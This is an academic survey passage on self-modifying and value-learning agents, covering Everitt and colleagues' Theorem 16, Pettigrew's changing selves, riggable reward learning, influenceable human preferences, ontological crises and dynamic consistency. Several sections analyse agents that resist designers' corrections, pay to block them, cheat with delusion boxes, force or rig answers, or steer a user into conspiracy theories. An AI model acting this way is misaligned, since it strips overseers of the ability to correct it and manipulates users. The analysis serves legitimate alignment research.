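In Theorem 16, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows exactly how each rewrite would change its behaviour and finds the best policy over an infinite future without effort. They prove that a self-modifying policy is worth exactly as much to this agent as the external actions it leads to, so it can never beat the best policy that doesn't self-modify. The theorem doesn't cover real programs, which have reasons to rewrite themselves because they are slow and make mistakes.

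The model exaggerates one of the agent's abilities by letting it make any rewrite at any time. Everitt and colleagues argue that their result therefore also applies to less capable agents, which have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. Their argument holds for an agent with fewer rewrites to choose from, but not for one that is worse at predicting a rewrite's effects.

Another assumption is that utility depends only on moves and percepts, and that the probability of a percept depends only on earlier moves and percepts, so rewrites as such affect neither. This excludes all three of Omohundro's exceptions, because in each of them the agent either cares about its stored utility function for its own sake or gains something in the world by changing it.

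The assumption also excludes the promise game of Miller and colleagues, where a realistic agent would add the penalty for breaking promises because it could predict Alice's response. So the realistic method preserves an agent's goals when nothing outside the agent responds to what they are, but may not otherwise. Hibbard's Proposition 4 has a similar limit, because he assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

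Finally, an agent can keep its utility function and cheat, as Omohundro's chess robot could by editing its count of wins. Theorem 16 does not rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins. Ring and Orseau calculate when a reinforcement-learning agent would cheat with a delusion box. If its average reward without the box is r, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.6 a step, the threshold is about 0.71.

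Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility function in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the current value of a variable in the world, which can change only every fourth step. An agent that watches the variable can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it faked its observations, it could only guess, and its average would fall to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching. It would lose that reason in a world it could already predict perfectly, although faking its observations would still gain it nothing.

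### Why the present self should be the judge

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents maximise exactly this measure. This gives designers a reason to build realistic agents, but it does not explain why an agent should care more about its present goals than its later ones. People who expect their values to change often think that the later values matter too.

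In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) compares a person to a company whose members are all of that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the current chief executive. The other selves cannot complain if the present self relies on its own beliefs, because they all want true beliefs and its own are its best attempt at them. But they could complain if it considered only its own utilities. Pettigrew therefore values each possible outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome would assign to it, and maximises the expected value of this average.

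His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her values, and all her selves on that path would give it, say, a utility of 6. Her past and present selves give police work only 2, but if she joins the police she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will give police work 18. If her future self gets weight w, she should join the police when 18w + 2(1 − w) is greater than 6, that is, when w is above 1/4.

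We can apply the same rule to the chess program by treating it as two selves, one before the rewrite and one after. The rewrite is worth 1.5 to the present self and 10 to the successor, while leaving the program alone is worth 6. If the successor gets weight w and the present self gets 1 − w, the program should accept the rewrite when 10w + 1.5(1 − w) > 6, or when w is more than about 0.53. The program decides as a realistic agent would if all the weight is on the present self, and as a hedonistic agent would if all of it is on the successor.

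Pettigrew rejects giving every self equal weight, though it may seem the fairest choice, because of what he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose someone can either make an oppressive society somewhat better or learn to value it as it is. Activism leads to an outcome that her past, present and future selves would each value at 4. Adapting leads to one that her past and present selves value at 2, but her future self values at 9. With equal weights, activism averages 4 and adapting about 4.3, so she should learn to love the oppression, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

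Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to the present self and to selves whose relevant values are close to its own. In one of his examples, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to want the money for his children by the time he retires. If the future self's weight were fixed, a strong enough wish to keep the money would outweigh Fernando's present wish to give it. Under Pettigrew's rule, the stronger that future wish is, the less weight it receives, so Fernando makes the commitment.

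An agent that follows this rule would probably refuse to become indifferent to chess, because its successor's values would be so far from its own. But it might accept a milder rewrite. Suppose a change would be worth 5 by its present utility function and 8 by its successor's, compared with 6 for staying the same. The agent would accept if it gave its successor's function a weight above 1/3, whereas a realistic agent would refuse. The successor would then measure closeness from its own new values, and it might accept another mild change for the same reason. The weight given to past selves would slow this drift, but a series of small rewrites could still lead the agent to goals it would have refused to adopt in one step.

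Pettigrew recognises that shifting weights make an agent exploitable. He imagines someone who turns down a free ticket to one musical in the morning and pays for a ticket to another, then pays again in the afternoon to swap it for the ticket she could have had for nothing. He denies that this makes her irrational, since she may have no reason to expect anyone to make her both offers. This defence is weaker for an agent whose code others can read, because they could work out which offers to make.

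Utilities from different selves must also be put on a common scale before they can be averaged. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. One way to fix a person's scale is to assign numbers to the outcomes that the person considers best and worst. A successor that is indifferent to everything has no best or worst outcome, so this method does not determine whether its satisfaction should count as 10, 0 or something in between.

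Some cases seem to favour counting later utilities but do not require it. Pettigrew imagines a diner who must choose between two pills, each with a dessert. The first pill will make him love lemon sorbet, though he will love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with the sorbet. The second will make him hate both, though he will hate the ice cream slightly less, and it comes with the ice cream. He should clearly take the first pill. But a realistic agent would also take it if its present utility function assigned value to enjoying dessert. The two approaches can give different answers only when the present self does not care whether the later one gets what it wants, as when Gandhi considers the murder pill. Pettigrew can reach the right answer there too, by giving the murderous self little or no weight.

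Pettigrew's rule is consistent with Theorem 16 because it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The value it gives to an outcome depends on which utility functions the agent will have, so it is not indifferent to rewrites as such. An agent can be fully rational by this rule and still have a reason to change its goals. The theorem assumes that the present self is the only judge, so it cannot settle whether the present self should be.

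### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent has the same reason to refuse a rewrite whether it would repair a bad goal or corrupt a good one. Suppose the designers of the chess program decide that it should often let beginners win. The corrected program would earn only 0.2 a step by the present program's utility function. The present program would therefore value the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, compared with 6 for staying as it is, and would give up as much as 3.6 to prevent the change. The formal model covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, but the same calculation applies when someone else makes them. Everitt and colleagues accept that their realistic agents would resist such corrections.

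A realistic agent may also remove other features its designers wanted. Designers often make a learner try random actions so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. These actions usually lower expected utility as the agent calculates it, so the agent may remove the code that produces them.

The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues describes several remedies. One is to adjust the utility function so that the agent is indifferent to correction. In the chess example, the designers could add 3.6 to the program's utility whenever they correct it, which would make both options worth 6. The program would then have no reason to resist correction, but also no reason to keep the correction mechanism working.

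Another remedy is to make the agent behave as if it were certain that nobody will ever change its software. It would then have no reason to prevent a correction. But it would also be careless about the changes it makes itself, so the designers would have to limit this assumption to their own corrections. They could instead build an agent that is still learning what its goal is, which may treat a correction as information about that goal.

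## Goals that are still being learned

Designers who cannot state a goal exactly can have the agent learn it in one of two ways. An agent with a *changing* goal has one utility function now and replaces it as it learns. An agent with an *uncertain* goal has several candidate utility functions and assumes that one of them is right. Evidence changes the probability it assigns to each candidate, but not which one is right. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess program that has not yet learned which positions are valuable. The program uses its rewards as evidence about a fixed utility function, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as possible.

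Both kinds of agent may change what they pursue after someone corrects them, but they can differ in whether they have an incentive to receive the correction.

### Why an agent might refuse to ask

Suppose an agent's goal should be either A or B, with equal probability. Pursuing A is worth 10 if A is right, pursuing B is worth 4 if B is right, and pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0. A person knows which goal is right, and the agent can ask without losing any value. An agent that asks gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 7. Without asking, the best it can do is pursue A, which is worth 5 on average.

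Suppose the agent has a changing goal. It currently wants A and will switch to B if the person says "B". Judged by A alone, not asking the person is worth 10, while asking is worth 5 because half the time the agent would end up pursuing B. Everitt and colleagues, crediting the point to Nate Soares, warn that a realistic agent whose utility function changes in this way will want to turn itself into an agent that does not learn.

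An agent can make a similar mistake even if it gives both goals equal weight. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that doesn't know whether to bake cakes or kill people, and can either bake one cake or kill three people. It values asking which goal is right at 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The same calculation gives the wrong result in the example of A and B. If the person says "A", the agent will pursue A, which is worth 5 under its present half-and-half goal. If the person says "B", it will pursue B, which is worth only 2 under that goal. Asking therefore seems to be worth 3.5, less than the 5 the agent gets by pursuing A at once. The mistake is to judge a later action by today's probabilities. The person will say "B" only if B is right, and in that case pursuing B is worth 4.

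For an agent with a changing goal, Armstrong proposes the same kind of compensation as the chess program's extra 3.6. When the agent switches from A to B, its score goes down by the 4 it expects from B and up by the 10 it would have expected from A, so it expects 10 either way. But until the switch, the agent acts as if it will always want A, and it would destroy everything it will later need for B to get slightly more of A.

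### Dewey's formula

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a formula for an agent with an uncertain goal. The agent considers every complete history *h* that might follow an action *a*, and every candidate utility function *u*:

value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × [Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)]

P(h | a) is the probability that the action leads to that history. The part in brackets is the history's average value over all the candidates, each weighted by its probability given everything that happens in that history. In the example, asking leads half the time to a history in which A has probability 1 and the agent gets 10. The other half of the time, it leads to a history in which B has probability 1 and the agent gets 4. The formula gives asking a value of 7, so the agent asks.

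I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, provided, among other conditions, that the agent's actions don't affect the facts it is uncertain about. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni prove a similar result for an agent that works out its own values in more detail. They assume that the agent currently values an option at the average of the valuations it might reach after reflection. Their theorem covers an agent that clarifies values it already holds, but not one whose values are replaced by an experience.

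The part of Dewey's formula in brackets depends only on the history, so it is a single utility function that never changes, as the online post *Value learners & wireheading* points out. This is why an agent with an uncertain goal has no reason to stop learning. If the agent is realistic, Theorem 16 applies to it, and it will keep acting well by that function, which includes the rule for learning from evidence. But this holds even if the learning rule is bad.

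Suppose the agent can also force the person to say "A", perhaps with a threat. The value of doing this depends on P(u | h). If the learning rule gives probability 1 to whatever the person says, forcing the answer is worth 10 under the formula. If the rule treats a forced answer as no evidence, A still has probability 0.5. The agent will then pursue A and expect to get 5.

| How the agent judges the future | Pursue A without asking | Ask | Force the answer "A" |
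|---|---|---|---|
| By its present half-and-half goal | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| By the goal it will then hold | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| By both candidates, ignoring forced answers | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Only the agent in the last row asks its question without forcing the answer. Dewey's formula produces this agent only if designers supply a learning rule that distinguishes honest answers from forced ones.

No real program can consider every complete history, and simple shortcuts bring back the agent's reason to rewrite itself. In the post's example, an agent that cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due just after that. Two years later, its successor will also look three years ahead, so it will care about repayment. The original agent would prefer a successor that ignores the debt.

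### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent can manipulate what it learns. They define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment, which they write as μ, settles how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

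P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is *riggable* if the agent can change the expected reward function (the probability-weighted average of the candidates) by choosing a different policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence the result of some unriggable processes.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is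 one half whichever parent the child asks, although the child's choice still determines the answer when the parents disagree.

A child with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts this kind of loss, whereas for every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions leads the agent to accept one.

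They also built the example as a small grid, with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square away and the mother two. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. They trained a standard agent, which accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and compared it with one that always treats the mother's answer as correct. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

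| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its average score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to hear it, because its learning rule counts only answers it has received. In the second case, it avoids hearing an answer it can predict. Until it asks someone, it gives each career a probability of one half, so it values the money at 5.

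Armstrong had earlier proposed a condition to prevent this avoidance. It requires that, whatever the agent does, its present probability for each goal equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. An agent that knows it will hear "doctor" should therefore already want to be a doctor. Asking honestly about A and B meets the condition, because A's probability is equally likely to go from 0.5 to 1 or to 0. Forcing the answer "A" violates it, because A's probability is certain to go from 0.5 to 1.

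A program can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Normally its reward function favours the side it plays, but before the toss it can arrange for the reward function to favour the other side. Either way, the reward function has a one-half chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the change, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning. Their stronger condition requires the average reward function to be the same whatever the program does, even given any particular fact. This excludes the chess case because, if the coin lands heads, the program's choice determines which side the reward function favours.

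For any unriggable learning process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But an uninfluenceable process may still learn strange goals that its designers did not intend. In the case of the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the correct goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

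Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. Designers could tell the agent to maximise the reward function that they would have written and put in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but that would not change what the designers would have written. This makes the process less flexible, since a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

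### When people's wishes can change

An agent could also get the answer "A" by persuading the person to want A. The answer would then be sincere, and if the agent's goal is to give people what they want, it would no longer be clear that B was ever right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI system's actions can change people's reward functions.

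In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them at first, but seeing them makes him want to. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore makes Bob a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. The system resembles a hedonistic agent, except that it changes Bob's utility function instead of its own.

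Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes avoids this only if he starts with his ordinary views. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the system will draw him back into conspiracy theories. The same standard can also lead people to stop wanting what they initially wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then score every step at −10.

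Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because a system can still choose clickbait that later loses the user's trust. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. They also observe that the same numbers fit a version of the example in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard.

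*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. It caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total, with both shifts measured against how the preferences would have developed under some baseline. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which for a teaching system might be a human tutor.

### When the goal's concepts disappear

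Learning about the world can also leave a goal defined in terms that the learner's model no longer contains, as happened to the robot whose new geological model had no "lodes". De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model contains. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms at all. A realistic agent therefore cannot simply judge this change by its present utility function.

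Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of percepts, which stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. Everitt and colleagues define goals this way. But de Blanc objects that designers care about the world outside the agent, and that an agent with such a goal might manipulate its own inputs.

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's utility function from its old model of the world to its new one. For each state in the new model, a map gives the probabilities that it corresponds to various states in the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map goes from the old model to the new one. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there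 and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that there are five locations. The best maps his program found match the two ends with the old ends, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle location matches the old second with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, as one would expect.

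The result is less natural for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location, the same map would make the middle location worth about 0.5, although the agent never had a reason to count any location as half a success. Even the original goal is ambiguous. In the old model, the right end was also the location three steps from the left end, but in the new model these are different locations. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible choice, though he allows that the agent might stop one step short of it.

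The translation also depends on the measure of similarity and on where the search for the maps begins. De Blanc's program started from random values and found several solutions that small changes could not improve, so he kept the best of ten runs. He calls the method "ad-hoc", and it is too slow for large models.

Some concepts may survive a change of model more reliably than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts are a function of another's, even if the two have different models of the same environment. The guarantee tolerates small errors in meeting the conditions. A goal stated in such concepts would be easier to carry into a new model, but designers would first have to find concepts that meet the conditions.

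An agent could also treat "the right end" and "three steps from the left" as two candidate goals, as in Dewey's formula, and ask its designers which they meant. De Blanc suggests that, before turning the agent on, designers translate the goal into every model it might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but only for models its designers had anticipated.

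## Dynamic consistency and where it fails

An agent can know exactly what it wants and still expect its future self to abandon its current plans. The ore robot is dynamically consistent, so it does not have this problem.

The economist Peter Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defines dynamic consistency using a decision tree, which lays out every choice and chance event an agent may face. At the start, the agent selects the plans it judges best for the whole tree. At any later point, it can select again, choosing the plans it judges best for the rest of the tree. Its planning is dynamically consistent if, at every such point, the new selection is exactly what remains of the original one.

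The definition allows an agent to respond to evidence, since a robot that digs south after reading "south" is following its plan. An observer can have trouble telling such a response from a change of mind. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again later. Someone who reverses her choice may be inconsistent, or may have learned something in between.

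An agent's tastes can also change without making it inconsistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. After pizza on Monday she wants pasta on Tuesday, but she could have planned that on Monday.

Constant tastes do not guarantee consistency either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one step higher. Yet the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather stay at 0 than end up at 1,000. His preferences never change, but wherever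 he plans to stop, he will want to go one step further when he gets there.

An agent that foresees departing from its plan has a reason to rewrite itself. It currently prefers the plan to what its future self will do instead, so by its present preferences, a rewrite that makes its future self carry out the plan is an improvement. The agent should be willing to give up something to get that rewrite.

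### Discounting

The ore robot multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay. Another agent might instead divide the value by one plus the delay in days. Suppose this second agent must choose between a reward of 100 on day 10 and a reward of 150 on day 12.

| Day of judgement | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 150 on day 12 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 150 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | Indifferent |
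| 8 | 33.3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 150, but by day 8 it would rather have the 100. It has learned nothing new and has used the same formula throughout. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to explain human behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day.

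Strotz (1955) was the first to analyse the problem formally, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a consumer who chooses the best spending plan for a coming period and later departs from it, even though his means and desires have turned out as he expected. Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on the delay, an agent is consistent only if it uses a fixed discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per day, the reward of 150 on day 12 is always worth 1.5 × 0.9² = 1.215 times as much as the reward of 100 on day 10, so the passage of time cannot reverse the preference.

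Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose weights also depend on their age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a single number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onward.

The agent may rescale its original weights, but it must multiply them all by the same factor. If the ratio between two weights changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent reverse its choice. In the example, the ratio of day 12's weight to day 10's falls from 11/13, about 0.85, on day 0 to 1/3 on day 10. The agent prefers to wait only while this ratio is above 100/150, about 0.67.

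An agent that cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later days, passes this test. It looks less far ahead each day but never changes its plan. An agent that always looks the same distance ahead fails, as did the one that took out a loan due just beyond its three-year horizon.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never collects any reward. Their agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward only once, at any step it chooses, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step, the agent decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second, it decides to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting like this forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would take the 3/4 at the third step.

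The criterion also suggests a rewrite that would make an inconsistent agent consistent. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would permanently install its day-0 weights, 1/11 for day 10 and 1/13 for day 12. On day 10, its successor would still compare 9.1 with 11.5 and would wait. By the day-0 agent's standard, the rewrite is worth about 2.4 more than leaving the program alone, so the agent would accept a loss of up to that amount to make it.

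This agent changes its discounting rule to keep its present preferences. If it kept the rule, its preference between the two rewards would change. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed discount factor.

The rewritten agent becomes more patient as it ages. On day 100 it gives the next day 101/102 of the weight it gives the present one, whereas the original program would give it half. The timing of the rewrite also matters, because an agent that cannot rewrite itself until day 8 already prefers the 100 by then and would install weights that make its successor take it.

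An agent that cannot rewrite itself may still be able to plan around its future choices, but it can end up with an outcome it values less than one it could get by rewriting itself. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward now that it values at 8. If it waits, its future self will choose between two paths that the present agent values at 9 and 5, and will pick the one worth 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 8, but it could get 9 if it could rewrite its future self.

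Slight inconsistency usually does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's weights change little in total, its loss, measured by its initial weights, is small. Rounding errors in a fixed discount factor are therefore not a serious problem. But small differences can add up over many steps. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the weights used at any two times differ by a total of only δ, yet the agent loses about (t − 2) × δ over t steps.

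### Attitudes to risk

An agent can be consistent about delay and still change its mind about risk. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and later writers turned it into a decision tree. The agent has a 0.89 probability of getting nothing and a 0.11 probability of choosing between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing.

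Suppose a draw gives people a 0.11 chance to choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble for $5 million. Before the draw, many prefer a plan to gamble, which gives a 0.10 chance of $5 million, over a plan to take the sure sum, which gives a 0.11 chance of $1 million. But if they reach the choice, many prefer the sure million to a gamble that could leave them with nothing.

An agent that maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, reaching the choice divides the expected utility of each plan by 0.11, which leaves the plans in the same order.

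An agent that deducts 20% from the expected utility of anything uncertain will have both preferences. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. Before the draw, both plans are uncertain, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.096 and the sure sum 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088. Once the agent reaches the choice, only the gamble is uncertain, so it is worth 0.8 × 10/11 × 1.2, about 0.87, and the sure sum is worth 1. Before the draw, the agent would therefore like to rewrite itself so that it will gamble.

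Preferring the gamble on arrival too would not solve the problem for people with the full pattern of preferences that Allais described, as Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. These people also prefer $1 million for certain to a 0.10 chance of $5 million, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. If the 0.89 branch of the tree pays $1 million instead of nothing, they will plan to take the sure sum, because it guarantees them $1 million. They will then depart from this plan if they prefer the gamble on arrival. Whichever they prefer on arrival, they are inconsistent in one of the two trees.

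### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, gives a general argument that rational agents avoid such preferences. He restates it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) as three conditions on an agent's rule for making choices:

1. The rule covers every finite decision tree.
2. At any point in a tree, the rule prescribes what it would prescribe if the rest of the tree were a separate problem.
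3. If two trees make the same probability distributions over outcomes available, the rule selects the same distributions in both, however the trees arrange the steps.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B in a direct choice, but reaches that choice only with probability p and otherwise gets Q. By condition 2, it still picks A if it gets there. It has therefore chosen "A with probability p, otherwise Q" over "B with probability p, otherwise Q". By condition 3, it must choose the same way if offered those two lotteries at the outset. So mixing A and B with the same chance of Q can never reverse the agent's preference between them. This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and people with Allais's preferences violate it.

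Hammond proves that his conditions also require the agent to have a complete and transitive ranking. If small changes in probability never cause sudden jumps in what the rule recommends, the agent must maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, the agent might, for example, have a ranking that no single utility function can represent, such as one that compares options by the probability of the best outcome and uses the probability of the second-best only to break ties.

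If condition 2 is right, an agent that violates independence will face some decision tree in which it wants to rewrite its later self. In that case, only agents that satisfy independence can be reflectively stable in every tree.

Hammond considers condition 2 almost a tautology, because an agent that reaches a certain point in the tree faces only the rest of it. He allows that an earlier resolution might still matter, but argues that one should then count keeping or breaking it among the consequences. He admits that if one extends the list of consequences far enough, the claim that only consequences matter becomes a tautology too. An agent that minds breaking a resolution could then choose as Allais's subjects do and still maximise expected utility, so the theorem constrains choices only once one has settled what counts as a consequence.

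### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects condition 2. The condition assumes that once the agent reaches the choice, the 0.89 chance of getting nothing no longer matters. Machina objects that this assumes what is in dispute, because for agents that violate expected utility, the value of one part of a lottery can depend on the rest. In his view, a risk the agent has already run is "consumed" but still relevant.

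When it reaches the choice, Machina's agent therefore still compares a 0.10 chance of $5 million with a 0.11 chance of $1 million, and it takes the gamble as planned. A resolute chooser would also carry out the original plan, but would do so despite a change of mind, while Machina's agent still prefers the gamble.

In one of Machina's examples, a mother has a single treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, she gives it to the winner. Under condition 2, she would be in the same position as before the toss and would want to toss again.

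Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, think this example depends on fairness and may matter less for a general theory of choice under risk. They propose a weaker version of condition 2. If one of the agent's best options at the start is still available later, and nothing new has become available, the agent has no reason to feel disappointed or elated, so it should still be willing to choose that option. For a consistent agent that has continuous preferences and likes better odds, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. The mother's preference for a coin toss violates betweenness, but an agent can satisfy betweenness and still have Allais's preferences.

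*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends preferences like Allais's on different grounds. If an agent values a prospect for its own sake, and not only for its possible outcomes, then the outcomes alone cannot show that its choices in these trees are irrational. Hill (2020) argues that the conflict comes entirely from a mistake in the standard formalisation of dynamic consistency, and that a better formalisation removes the conflict.

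People with such preferences do not generally behave like Machina's agent, at least when the odds are unknown. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn, before and after they received a signal. Most of those who disliked unknown odds, an attitude that theorists often model with a set of priors, violated dynamic consistency, condition 2 or both. They were more likely to satisfy condition 2 than dynamic consistency. A designer could still build an agent that uses Machina's solution.

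If Machina is right, an agent can violate independence and still be reflectively stable, provided its program keeps a record of the risks it has run. The agent that deducts 20% for uncertainty would choose to become an agent that keeps this record, because before the draw it wants a successor that will gamble, and a successor that still counts the 0.89 chance of nothing will gamble.

The hyperbolic agent does something similar when it installs its day-0 weights. Both agents make their successors judge later choices from the original agent's point of view. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed discount factor doesn't need to do this, because it would reach the same decisions from any later point of view. Reflective stability therefore requires an agent to maximise expected utility only if one also accepts condition 2.

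### Which preferences an unstable agent would adopt

Armstrong, in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, suggests asking what stable preferences an agent with unstable preferences would settle into, rather than simply ruling such agents out. He regards it as almost a theorem that expected utility maximisers are stable, with exceptions such as when other agents care about the agent's internal structure or when it has trouble trusting itself. Agents of other kinds are under pressure to become like expected utility maximisers, because they can lose resources for no gain. The pressure depends on how often they face such losses, so an agent that makes trillions of related decisions has a strong reason to change, while an agent that makes only one has none.

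Armstrong describes two ways an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could respond. It could follow its existing preferences but keep track of its past decisions, and choose differently whenever its preferences would lead to a needless loss. Or it could choose once, at the outset, among all possible policies.

The second method can remove the preference for certainty that made the agent unstable. If the agent that deducts 20% for uncertainty chooses a policy for its whole future, and that future will be uncertain whichever policy it picks, the deduction applies equally to every policy and does not change their ranking. The agent therefore picks the policy that maximises expected utility, and its successor will take the gamble over the sure $1 million whenever it gets the choice.

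Real agents cannot store their whole history or compare every policy, so they would have to use some approximation, and Armstrong points out that their preferences do not determine which one. Limits on memory, computing power and planning horizon could each lead the same agent to different stable preferences. He had already found that satisficers could end up behaving in very different ways, and that an agent that roughly maximises one utility function might turn into one that exactly maximises another.

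This is a problem for designers who choose unstable preferences for their advantages. For example, some unstable preferences protect an agent from "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts money from it by promising an enormous reward that it considers extremely unlikely. The agent may lose that protection when it makes its preferences stable.

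## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

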